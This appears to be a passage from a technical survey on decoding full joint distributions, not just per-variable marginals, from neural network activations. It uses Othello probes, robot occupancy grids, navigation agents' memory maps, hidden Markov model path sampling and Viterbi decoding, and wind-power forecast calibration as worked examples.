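For Othello, Garg used 1,000 random games, a ceiling of 100% and three floors, each with more information than the one before. The first floor uses only the move number and the square's position. The second also uses the square's distance from the last move, whether the square was played in the last four moves, and by whom. The third is the classifier described earlier, which is based on who first played on each square and when, but ignores flips.

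| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Headroom recovered above the first floor | Headroom recovered above the third floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 74% | 33% | −30% |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 89% | 72% | 45% |
| Mine/yours, linear | 99% | 96% | 92% |

How informative the black/white probes seem depends heavily on which floor they are compared with. The linear probe seems informative against the first floor but falls below the third. The mine/yours result hardly changes with the floor. All these figures are for single squares, so they do not show whether a decoder has the right joint distribution.

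Garg also found that a ceiling can change with the data. He trained transformers to combine simulated studies of the same effect, then tested them on noisier studies. A probe for the studies' total precision explained 64% of the variance on the original kind of data and 40% on the noisier kind. The exact ceiling fell from 82% to 47%, while the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The noisier data were less informative, but the network still captured a similar share of the available information.

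The same calculation works for joint log loss when the exact posterior is known. In the coin example, the marginals-only loss of 3.66 bits can serve as the floor and the exact loss of 3.40 bits as the ceiling. A full decoder with a loss of 3.45 bits would recover 0.21 bits of the 0.26-bit gap, or about 81%. In Othello the exact loss is zero, but a fair floor would require also giving the structured decoder the list of placements.

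### When a decodable posterior shows that a network represents probabilities

A gap that passes both controls still has two possible explanations. The network may have worked out how the squares depend on each other, or its activations may preserve the input in a form that makes it easy for the decoder to do so. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a network performs Bayesian computation because a posterior can be decoded from it. A strong enough decoder can also recover the posterior from the raw input.

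The proposed *functional information bottleneck* test therefore has two requirements. The activations must contain enough information to decode the posterior, and they must no longer contain the details of the input that do not affect it. The test uses one probe to decode the exact posterior and another to reconstruct the input.

Kalburge and Lengyel applied the test to small networks on problems with known posteriors. In two tasks, a network with one layer of 200 hidden units received noisy signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons and estimated either one shared quantity or the sum of two quantities. In another task, a recurrent network tracked a hidden number that changed over time. For comparison, they built a "copycat" network that passes its inputs along unchanged and a network that encodes only the posterior.

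In the two static tasks, probes decoded the posterior reasonably well, but the trained networks mostly compressed their inputs no more than the copycat did. The recurrent networks discarded some old observations, though fewer than the optimal method would, and posteriors were harder to decode from them than from either comparison network. Reducing the recurrent network from 13 hidden units to 5 did not change this. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that training a network to perform well does not generally make it represent posteriors, contrary to earlier claims about similar networks.

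Nikolaou and colleagues report that a transformer's activations almost always determine its input, so requiring a transformer to discard the input is demanding. Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker requirement, that a linear readout can isolate the posterior even though the input remains. Their networks did not consistently meet this requirement either. When the task was to estimate a sum, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks.

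For a board, the weaker standard suggests allowing the full decoder only a linear readout of the activations. The structured part of the decoder then combines the readout's outputs with the marginals. A copycat control would give the same decoder the list of moves instead of the activations. If it does as well from the moves, the decoder could be computing the dependence itself. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as part of the hypothesis. A linear readout tests whether the activations already contain the dependence in a simple form, while a large nonlinear decoder tests whether it can be recovered from them at all.

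### When the source of the dependence does not matter

For monitoring, it can be reasonable to ignore where the dependence came from. An operator who wants to know the true board needs accurate, calibrated probabilities, and a decoder that fills gaps with the rules of the game is more useful than one that does not. The best choice for this purpose is the decoder with the lowest joint log loss and good coverage, even if the rules account for all of its advantage over the product decoder.

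The argument is sound as long as the rules stay the same. Suppose a structured decoder trained on fields with exactly one mine gives 99% of its probability to the two legal boards and splits the other 1% between "mine, mine" and "clear, clear". Its loss is 1.01 bits on one-mine fields, but 7.64 bits on fields with no mines or two mines. The product decoder's loss is 2 bits on both. If more than about 15% of fields have no mines or two mines, the product decoder has the lower average loss. A decoder that reads the rule from the activations could adapt to each field.

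The source of the dependence also matters to anyone monitoring the network. If the network no longer represents a piece correctly, a decoder may use the rules to restore it and still return the correct board. That helps someone who wants to know the position, but it hides the error from someone trying to predict the network's next move.

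## Decoding a map of a grid

Roboticists have multiplied the probabilities of individual map cells since the 1980s, so the effects on maps are well documented. They build their maps from sensor readings rather than a network's activations, but they multiply the probabilities in the same way as a product decoder.

### The occupancy grid

An *occupancy grid* divides a robot's surroundings into cells and stores one number for each, the probability that the cell is blocked. Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, gives the rule for updating a cell after a new reading r:

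P(blocked | all readings) ∝ P(r | blocked) × P(blocked | earlier readings)

The program then does the same calculation for "free" and rescales the two values to add up to 1. Every cell starts at 0.5. If an ideal range sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, the nearer cells go to 0, the cell at that distance goes to 1, and the cells behind it stay at 0.5. With a noisy sensor, the probabilities approach these values over several readings. The probability of a complete map is the product of the cells' probabilities.

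Elfes assumed that cells are independent mainly because a map of m × m cells has 2^(m²) possible states, too many to track. He also argued that the state of one cell does not generally cause the state of another, that the resulting maps were good enough for their uses, and that the simple calculation made robots fast. He made an exception for tasks such as recovering the precise shape of an object, which need a model that includes dependence between cells.

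The argument about causes applies only before the robot takes any readings. A reading that covers several cells makes them dependent even if they were independent beforehand. Robbiano, Chong and colleagues (2019) add in *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* that most objects are larger than a cell, so neighbouring cells are dependent even before any readings.

### Three cells and one reading

Suppose a corridor has three cells, each independently blocked with probability 0.5. A noise-free sensor with a wide beam then detects that at least one cell is blocked. This rules out one of the eight possible maps and leaves the other seven equally likely. Each cell is blocked in four of the seven, so its exact marginal is 4/7. The table compares the exact posterior with the product of these marginals.

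| Event | Exact probability | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 is free | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Cells 1 and 2 are free | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| All three cells are free | 0% | 7.9% |
| All three cells are blocked | 14.3% | 18.7% |

The product of the marginals gives a probability of 7.9% to a clear corridor, which the reading has ruled out. The total correlation is only 0.15 bits, so a small loss in bits can correspond to a serious error about whether the corridor is clear, which is what matters to a robot.

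The error grows if the robot moves closer and finds that cells 1 and 2 are free. Cell 3 must then be blocked, but the occupancy grid updates each cell separately, so it leaves cell 3's probability of being blocked at 4/7. It therefore gives a clear corridor a probability of 43%, even though every reading was correct and the first ruled out a clear corridor.

Repeated readings cause another error. If the robot takes the first reading ten times from the same place, the last nine add no information, and each exact marginal stays at 4/7. Elfes's rule multiplies the odds by 4/3 every time, because the reading is certain if the cell is blocked and has a probability of 3/4 if it is free. After ten readings, the rule gives each cell a 95% probability of being blocked.

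A probe trained on true maps can avoid this last error. Training compares its outputs with the true state of each cell, so it can learn to output 4/7 whether there has been one reading or ten. Multiplying its outputs would still give the clear corridor a probability of 7.9%.

### Calculating with more than one cell at a time

Sebastian Thrun argued in 2003 that updating each cell separately produces conflicting maps even when the sensors have no noise. He instead used a *forward sensor model*, which gives the probability of a reading for a complete map, to search for the map that best explains all the readings together. According to Robbiano and colleagues, the method assumes that each range reading has a single source within the sensor's cone. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the source of each reading from the current map and using those estimates to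 improve the map.

In the corridor, this approach would infer that cell 3 must be blocked if the other two are free. Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues (2018) point out in *Confidence-rich grid mapping* that Thrun's method needs all the readings in advance and returns only the most likely map, with no measure of confidence. It therefore provides no joint distribution to test for calibration.

Confidence-rich mapping processes readings as they arrive and returns a measure of confidence for each cell. For each reading, the program calculates the probability that each cell along the sensor's line of sight caused it. It multiplies the cell's expected occupancy by the probability that every nearer cell is free, then adjusts the result for the measured distance. The program then updates its estimate for each cell using its current estimates for the others.

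This reduces the effect of repeated readings. If Elfes's rule recalculated its probabilities from the other cells' current values in the same way, ten identical readings would raise each corridor cell to 77% instead of 95%. That is still above 4/7 (about 57%), because the program keeps only the marginals between readings and discards the dependence between cells that each reading creates.

Agha-mohammadi and colleagues tested confidence-rich mapping on a simulated map of 1,600 cells. Their main score adds up the amount by which each cell's error exceeds a set multiple of its stated standard deviation, so it penalises overconfidence. Confidence-rich mapping lowered this score by about a third at all five noise levels. Its average error was smaller than the standard grid's at the four lower noise levels, but slightly larger at the highest.

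On four other datasets, three of them from real sensors, the score fell by factors of 1.4 to 5.3. These gains are useful but much smaller than the improvement of up to "two orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's conclusion. The score is also computed separately for each cell, so it does not test the probabilities of whole maps.

The largest improvement came from a drone whose misaligned camera data showed a thin stand in two places. The standard grid marked both as blocked with high confidence, while confidence-rich mapping spread a less confident estimate over the possible locations. Neither map could represent that the stand was in one place or the other, the same dependence as in the two-cell minefield.

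Robbiano and colleagues kept a probability for every possible map and updated all of these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each set of readings. They tested this method on all 65,536 possible maps of 16 cells, with readings that detected a blocked cell 80% of the time and gave false alarms 8% of the time. They measured the divergence between the cell probabilities and the true map on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 11.1. The average was 0.58 with the joint calculation and 2.31 with independent updates.

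The program kept most of the improvement when it tracked dependence only between nearby cells. An approximation that considered 2^8 combinations at a time had a divergence of 0.60, and one that considered 2^4 had a divergence of 0.70. In a simulated sonar search, both approximations separated two underwater objects that independent updates merged into one. In a larger search, a single sonar beam covered so many cells that only the 2^4 approximation was practical.

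These results show that modelling dependence during the calculation improves the marginals. The program returns only the marginals, and the researchers scored only those, so they did not test whether the joint distribution is calibrated.

### A map in the memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) decoded maps from the activations of a recurrent network that controlled a simulated agent in digital replicas of real houses. The agent could sense its position and heading but had no vision or touch. It was given a point to reach and succeeded in 95.1% of attempts in buildings it had not encountered during training.

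The map decoder reads the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory at the end of a journey. It outputs the probability that each cell in a 96 × 96 grid is free, and is limited to cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its layers share information between cells, but it outputs a separate probability for each one, so it is a product decoder.

The decoder's probabilities are unlikely to be calibrated even for single cells. Wijmans and colleagues trained it with *focal loss*, which is log loss with less weight on cells the decoder already predicts well, and they gave blocked cells three times the weight of free ones. With their settings, a calculation shows that the loss is lowest when the decoder outputs 0.60 for a cell whose true probability of being blocked is 0.5, and 0.77 for a cell whose true probability is 0.9. This weighting helps a decoder find rare classes, but anyone who needs probabilities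 would have to recalibrate the outputs or train with ordinary log loss.

Wijmans and colleagues scored the maps by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the decoded and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Over 5,000 journeys, the score averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an agent with random weights that followed the same paths. This is good evidence that training made the memory more informative about the surroundings.

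The score gives one number per map, but it measures only how many cells match. If a decoder wrongly marks one cell as blocked in a corridor one cell wide and 50 cells long, the overlap of the free cells is still 98%, even though the decoded map has no route through the corridor. Wijmans and colleagues reported no score for the connectivity or route lengths of the decoded maps.

Even cell-based scores can rank networks differently. For agents with a depth camera, overlap was higher with the untrained network (42.9%) than with the trained one (40.1%), but accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells was higher with the trained network (61.8%) than with the untrained one (53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues considered the evidence for maps in these agents inconclusive.

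Another of their experiments gives better evidence about routes. They gave a blind agent's final memory to a second agent and trained the second agent to repeat the journey. It scored 85.0% for route efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, and took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. The second agent scored about 13 points lower when given an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The trained agent's memory therefore contains information that helps plan a whole route, whether or not the map decoder recovers it.

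When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often predicted another wall parallel to it. Suppose this second wall is five cells long, has no gaps, and is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring columns. All ten cells then have an exact marginal of 0.5. An agent that moves horizontally and vertically can cross both columns only in a row where both cells are free. The product decoder gives the existence of such a row a probability of 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%, but the true probability is zero.

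### Maps from language models and maze solvers

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied a similar probe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it solved navigation tasks on grids that the prompt described completely. The probe received the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. The researchers built a map by taking the most probable label for each cell.

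This procedure can break the rule that a grid contains exactly one agent. Suppose the probe gives each of four cells a 0.25 probability of containing the agent and a 0.75 probability of being open. The most probable label is "open" for all four, so the decoded map has no agent. Drawing each cell's label independently would put exactly one agent on the map only 42% of the time.

Some studies decode other features of a grid. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the activations of a transformer trained on paths through grids explained about 93% of the variance in the coordinates of grid locations. This shows that the network represents where places are, but doesn't show whether it represents which cells are blocked. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes two 2024 studies of transformers trained to solve mazes, one of which found that the activations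 for a single token can linearly encode which parts of the maze connect.

Connections between cells can be highly dependent. For example, a 5×5 maze with exactly one route between any two cells always has 24 of its 40 possible passages open. If a product decoder has no other information and gives every passage a 0.6 probability of being open, only about one in 900 of its sampled mazes has exactly one route between any two cells. Even among the samples with 24 open passages, more than 99% contain a loop and a part that is cut off.

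### Test quantities for maps

Tests of a map decoder need to respond to how the cells are arranged as well as how many there are. Each quantity below has a single value for any complete map, so the ranking tests described earlier can use it to compare the true map with samples from the decoder.

The *number of free cells* is the easiest to compute. In the corridor, its variance is 0.49 under the exact posterior and 0.73 under the product of marginals, so the product's distribution is too wide. A decoder can pass this test and still put the free cells in the wrong places, as the mazes with 24 open passages show.

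*Connectivity* can mean the number of separate free regions, or whether a route exists between two chosen cells. A program can check for a route by starting at one cell and repeatedly marking every free neighbour. In the uncertain wall example, the true map never has a route across, but 76% of the product decoder's samples do. Because a route either exists or doesn't, a reliability table also works, using the share of samples with a route as the stated probability.

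Connectivity often matters because of how researchers generate maps. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes random 10×10 mazes with about 30% of cells blocked, each checked for connected regions to ensure that navigation is possible. If every cell were independently blocked with probability 0.3, a map would average 1.2 free cells with no free neighbour. Many such isolated cells in decoded maps would therefore suggest that the decoder had not captured the connectivity rule.

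*Shortest-path length* also shows whether the decoder is right about how many steps a detour adds. Suppose the route through the corridor takes 4 steps and the only alternative takes 10. After the first reading, the true length is always 10, but the product decoder assigns a probability of 7.9% to a length of 4. If some maps have no route, the test can rank them above every finite length.

Researchers should choose the start and goal before looking at the decoded maps and include pairs for which the evidence leaves the route uncertain. In a nearly empty room, almost every sample will have a route of the correct length, even if the decoder represents the dependence between cells badly.

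Testing fixed routes may still underestimate the danger for a robot that searches the map for the best route. Suppose there are ten separate corridors like the one above, each with a reading that shows a blockage. The product decoder gives each corridor a 7.9% chance of being clear, and therefore a 56% chance that at least one of the ten is clear, although all ten are blocked. A test for this use should therefore include the quantity that the robot acts on, such as the length of the best available route.

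## Decoding a path of hidden states and choosing one answer to report

The states in a path follow one another in time, which makes exact calculation much easier than for a map. With three possible states at each of 100 steps, there are about 5 × 10^47 paths. If the states come from a hidden Markov model, a short program can still sample from the exact distribution over those paths and find the most probable path. We can then use the exact distribution to ask which answer a decoder should give when it can give only one.

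### Filtered beliefs, smoothed beliefs and complete paths

A hidden Markov model consists of three tables. The first gives the probability start(s) that the path begins in state s. The second gives the probability T(s → s′) of moving from state s to state s′ at the next step, and the third gives the probability E(s, x) that state s produces the visible symbol x. The probability of a path s_1, …, s_n together with the symbols x_1, …, x_n is

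start(s_1) × E(s_1, x_1) × T(s_1 → s_2) × E(s_2, x_2) × … × T(s_(n−1) → s_n) × E(s_n, x_n)

A decoder can aim at any of three distributions:

- The *filtered belief* at step t is the distribution of S_t given the symbols up to and including step t.
- The *smoothed belief* at step t is the distribution of S_t given all n symbols.
- The *path distribution* is the joint distribution of S_1 to S_n given all n symbols.

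A worked two-step example with states A, B and C shows how they differ. The path starts in A or B with equal probability. From A it stays in A or moves to C with equal probability, and from B it always stays in B. At each step, the current state produces the symbol 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.8 in state B and 0.4 in states A and C.

Suppose the symbols are 0 and then 1. The 0 is three times as likely in A as in B, so the filtered belief at step 1 is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The 1 favours B, and a path that is in B at step 2 must have started there, so the smoothed belief at step 1 is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At step 2, the last step, the filtered and smoothed beliefs are both 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. The possible paths are A-A and A-C, each with probability 0.3, and B-B, with probability 0.4.

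Both beliefs about step 1 are calibrated, although they differ. The path starts in A for 75% of the sequences that begin with 0, and for 60% of those that begin with 0 and then 1.

### Which belief a probe can read

In a causal transformer, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues state formally in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). A probe that predicts the current hidden state from the current activations can therefore do no better than the filtered belief. The smoothed belief also depends on later symbols, which the network has not yet read.

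One could train a probe to decode an earlier state from the activations at a later token. However, training a network only to predict the next symbol does little to make it revise its probabilities for past states, because its probabilities for the current state contain all the information needed for the prediction.

Balcells and colleagues gave six large language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They fitted linear probes to 1,000 positions late in each sequence and tested them on 4,000 others. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the exact beliefs. Replacing the part of the activations that encoded the belief with one that encoded an unrelated belief made the language models' predictions much worse, so they were using this information. But explained variance does not measure calibration, and a linear regression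 can output negative probabilities.

The result was weaker in more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a student language model trained on text from a teacher model, which the researchers steered according to a hidden variable with eight states. The student's best layer explained 49% of the variance in the exact beliefs. The probe's most probable state was right at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer with access to the steered teacher.

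A good fit does not prove that the network learned to track the hidden state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. When the symbols gave strong evidence about the state, a linear probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the exact beliefs. Probes on an untrained network and on only the last four symbols gave similar results. The probe's target was the belief about S_t before the network reads x_t, whereas the filtered belief also takes x_t into account. Anyone comparing such studies has to check which symbols the target belief is based on.

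### Why multiplying over time fails

Multiplying the filtered beliefs ignores later symbols at every step but the last. Multiplying the smoothed beliefs corrects this, but both products treat the steps as independent. In the example, they give:

| Path | Correct probability | Product of filtered beliefs | Product of smoothed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-A | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.18 |
| A-C | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.18 |
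| B-B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A-B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B-A | 0 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| B-C | 0 | 0.075 | 0.12 |

Both products give the highest probability to the path A-B, which cannot occur. The filtered product's loss is 1.05 bits above the minimum and the smoothed product's is 0.97 bits above it, so using the later symbol reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.97 bits are the total correlation between the two steps.

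Over a longer path, the product of the marginals overestimates how often the state changes. If there are two states, each with a 0.9 probability of staying the same at the next step, and the symbols carry no information, then every marginal is 0.5. A true path of 100 steps changes state 9.9 times on average, but a path drawn from the product changes 49.5 times.

### Drawing complete paths

*Forward filtering with backward sampling* draws paths from the exact distribution. It has four steps:

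1. Compute the filtered belief f_1 at the first step by multiplying start(s) by E(s, x_1) for each state and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
2. For each later step, compute f_t(s′) as proportional to E(s′, x_t) × [sum over s of f_(t−1)(s) × T(s → s′)].
3. Draw the last state, S_n, from f_n.
4. Work backwards. Once the state s′ at step t + 1 is known, draw the state at step t with probabilities proportional to f_t(s) × T(s → s′).

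The backward pass does not need the later symbols again. They affect the belief about S_t only through S_(t+1), and the program already took them into account when it drew S_(t+1).

In the example, the program first draws the state at step 2, which is A with probability 0.3, C with probability 0.3 or B with probability 0.4. If it draws A or C, the weight of B at step 1 is 0.25 × 0, so the first state must be A. If it draws B, the first state must be B. The samples therefore have the correct path probabilities, and the path A-B never appears. The first state is A in 60% of samples, even though the program stored only its filtered probability of 0.75.

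Bæk, Coll Macià and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models*, prove the same result with the directions reversed, so that a program first works backwards through the symbols and then draws the states forwards. They applied this method to counts of a fetal lamb's movements in 225 five-second intervals, using a model with quiet and active states. The standard decoding methods, described below, both returned a path with two active periods. In 1,000 sampled paths, the number of active periods ranged from one to five, and the probability of exactly two was only about 50%. The decoded path had seven active intervals, but the probability that the lamb was active in more than ten was more than 15%.

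The number of switches, the time spent in a state and the longest unbroken run are good quantities for testing a path decoder. Bæk and colleagues also calculate the distributions of these quantities exactly, without sampling, by adding a counter to the hidden state. To count switches, for instance, the program tracks pairs such as "two switches so far, now in the active state".

The same procedure can turn a probe's outputs into paths if the probe supplies the filtered belief at each step and the researcher supplies the table T. If the probe's beliefs are only approximate, the sampled paths need the coverage tests described earlier. Because the dependence between steps comes from T, a good result does not show that the network represents that dependence.

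X tried to recover the transition table T from the activations. He sorted them into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. When the symbols were highly informative, the recovered table had a divergence of 0.114 from the true one, compared with 0.379 after shuffling the cluster labels. But an untrained network did nearly as well, at 0.120. Training clearly helped only with moderately informative symbols, where it lowered the divergence from 0.271 to 0.221. With weak symbols, the recovered table was no better than one from random labels.

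### Wind power over 72 hours

Wind power forecasts provide empirical evidence of how assuming independence over time affects calibration. They predict amounts of power, starting from weather predictions, so the evidence is about the statistics and not about neural networks. Thorarinsdottir, Løland and Lenkoski (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production*, forecast Germany's total wind power for each of the next 72 hours. One of their models included correlation between the errors in neighbouring hours, while two others treated the errors as independent.

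For single hours, the independent models looked adequate. Their 80% intervals for the first day contained the true value 77% of the time, compared with 81% for the correlated model. Their continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the first day was better, at 564 megawatts against 676 for the correlated model. CRPS compares the whole predicted distribution for an hour with the outcome, and lower is better.

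The joint check ranked the true sequence of 24 hourly values among sampled sequences by how central each one was. Both independent models clearly failed, while the correlated model was close to calibrated. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues then added a copula to each model to represent the dependence between hours, after which all three had about the same joint calibration.

The table shows the effect on two quantities that depend on the whole period, for the independent model that benefited most. Lower scores are better.

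| CRPS, in megawatts | Independent errors | Independent errors with copula | Correlated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 72 hours | 37,712 | 30,465 | 34,868 |
| Highest hourly value in 72 hours | 1,679 | 935 | 946 |

Without the copula, the predicted range of the total was too narrow, because errors in neighbouring hours tend to have the same sign and so add up. The forecasts of the highest value were too high, because an extreme error is more likely among 72 independent errors than among correlated ones. Adding the copula hardly changed the average error of the central forecast for the total, which went from 43,010 to 43,390 megawatts. Dependence mainly affects the spread of a total, as with the piece counts on a board. A slight bias in the total remained even with the copula.

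These results support calibrating a decoder's marginals first and then modelling dependence. They do not show that one fixed copula would suit hidden states whose dependence changes with the input.

### Choosing one path

A user may want a single path instead of a distribution. *Posterior decoding* reports the most probable state at each step, using the smoothed beliefs. *Viterbi decoding* reports the most probable complete path. In the example, posterior decoding returns A-B, because A is the most probable state at step 1, with probability 0.6, and B is the most probable at step 2, with probability 0.4. Viterbi decoding returns B-B.

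The Viterbi algorithm is the forward pass of the sampling procedure with "sum over s" replaced by "maximum over s". At each step, it stores for every state the probability of the most probable path ending there and the state before it on that path. It then picks the final state with the highest value and follows the stored states back. In the example, without rescaling, the best paths ending in A, C and B have values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08, so the algorithm picks B as the final state and traces it back to B.

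Each method is the best one for a particular way of counting errors:

| Reported path | Probability that it is entirely right | Expected number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0 | 1.0 |
| A-A or A-C | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| B-B | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A-B has the fewest expected errors, even though it is certain to contain at least one. It suits someone who will use each step separately, for example to mark the likely state beside every symbol in a text. B-B is the better choice for someone who will pass the complete path to another program and needs all of it to be right.

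The same choice arises in multi-label classification, where a program assigns several labels to one item, such as the topics of a document. *Hamming loss* is the share of labels that are wrong, and *subset 0/1 loss* is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues explain in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) that choosing the most probable value of each label minimises expected Hamming loss, while choosing the most probable combination of labels minimises expected subset 0/1 loss. The marginals are enough to minimise Hamming loss, but minimising subset 0/1 loss can require the entire joint distribution.

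The most probable complete state and the state made of each variable's most probable value are the same when the variables are independent given the evidence. A product decoder assumes this independence, so its most probable board is always made of the most probable labels. The two answers also coincide whenever one complete state has a probability above 0.5, because each of its parts must then have a marginal probability above 0.5. Reporting each variable's most probable value therefore lowers the chance of being entirely right by less than 0.5, if at all.

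The joint mode can get far more individual variables wrong than the separate modes do. For example, suppose a minefield of 64 cells has 66 possible arrangements: all cells clear, all cells mined, and the 64 arrangements with exactly one clear cell. If "all clear" is very slightly more probable than each of the others, it is the joint mode, yet it gets 97% of cells wrong on average. The separate modes give "all mined", which gets 3% wrong and is almost as likely to be entirely right. For n two-valued variables, the gap in Hamming loss can approach (n − 2)/(n + 2), and it cannot exceed that value when n is above 3.

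Finding the joint mode takes little computation for a hidden Markov model, but not for every structured decoder. In probabilistic classifier chains, a kind of autoregressive decoder, exact search is too slow beyond about 15 labels, according to *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (Loza Mencía, Kulessa and colleagues, 2021). For larger problems, researchers use methods such as beam search, which keeps only a limited number of the most probable partial answers at each step and can miss the best one. An autoregressive decoder for a 64-square board would need such a method.

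### Rules between the two extremes

Posterior decoding can be restricted to possible paths. In the example, this gives A-A or A-C, each with 1.1 expected errors, instead of B-B. Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, point out that some earlier methods excluded only paths that the transition table forbids, although a path is also impossible if one of its states never produces the symbol observed at that step. Even with every impossible path excluded, the restricted decoder sometimes returned paths with very low probabilities in their experiments.

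Another proposal is to choose the path with the highest expected number of correctly decoded pairs of neighbouring states, which is a step from scoring single states towards scoring complete paths. Lember and Koloydenko found that this method can return an impossible path even when ordinary posterior decoding returns a possible one, and that this happened fairly often in their tests.

Their own family of decoders includes a rule that combines the two standard criteria. In the form that Bæk and colleagues use, it picks the path that maximises

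(1 − α) × [sum over t of log P(S_t = s_t | all symbols)] + α × log P(path | all symbols)

This is posterior decoding at α = 0 and Viterbi decoding at α = 1. Any α above 0 rules out impossible paths, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A modified Viterbi algorithm that adds the smoothed beliefs at each step can find the best path. In the example, the rule returns A-B at α = 0, A-A or A-C for larger values up to 0.29, and B-B above that.

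Bæk and colleagues choose α by simulation. They generate sequences from the fitted model, decode them with many values of α, and plot the share of correct states against the logarithm of the path probability. They pick the α where a 45-degree line meets the resulting bow-shaped curve. Across nine three-state models, the chosen value ranged from 0.123 to 0.45, so no single α suits every problem. The 45-degree line is a convention that gives a reasonable compromise, but it does not account for how much different errors matter to a particular user.

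They also measured how often each method decoded a whole block of neighbouring steps correctly. Posterior decoding was best for single steps, the hybrid rule for blocks of intermediate size, and Viterbi decoding for very long blocks. A user who needs short stretches of a path to be right therefore has good reason to use the hybrid rule. Hüllermeier and colleagues offer a similar compromise for evaluation, with losses in which one parameter interpolates between Hamming and subset loss.

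The most probable path can be atypical even when it is the right one to report. Lember and Koloydenko give the example of a biased coin, whose most probable sequence of tosses is the more likely side every time. Viterbi paths likewise tend to change state too rarely, so estimates of the number of switches should come from sampled paths.

The probability reported with a path should come from the path distribution, whichever rule selected the path. B-B has probability 0.4, although the product of its smoothed beliefs is 0.16. The hybrid score is not a probability either. At α = 0.2, exponentiating the score of A-A gives 0.20, but the path's actual probability is 0.3. If the user receives A-B, the report should state separately that A has probability 0.6 at step 1 and B has probability 0.4 at step 2.
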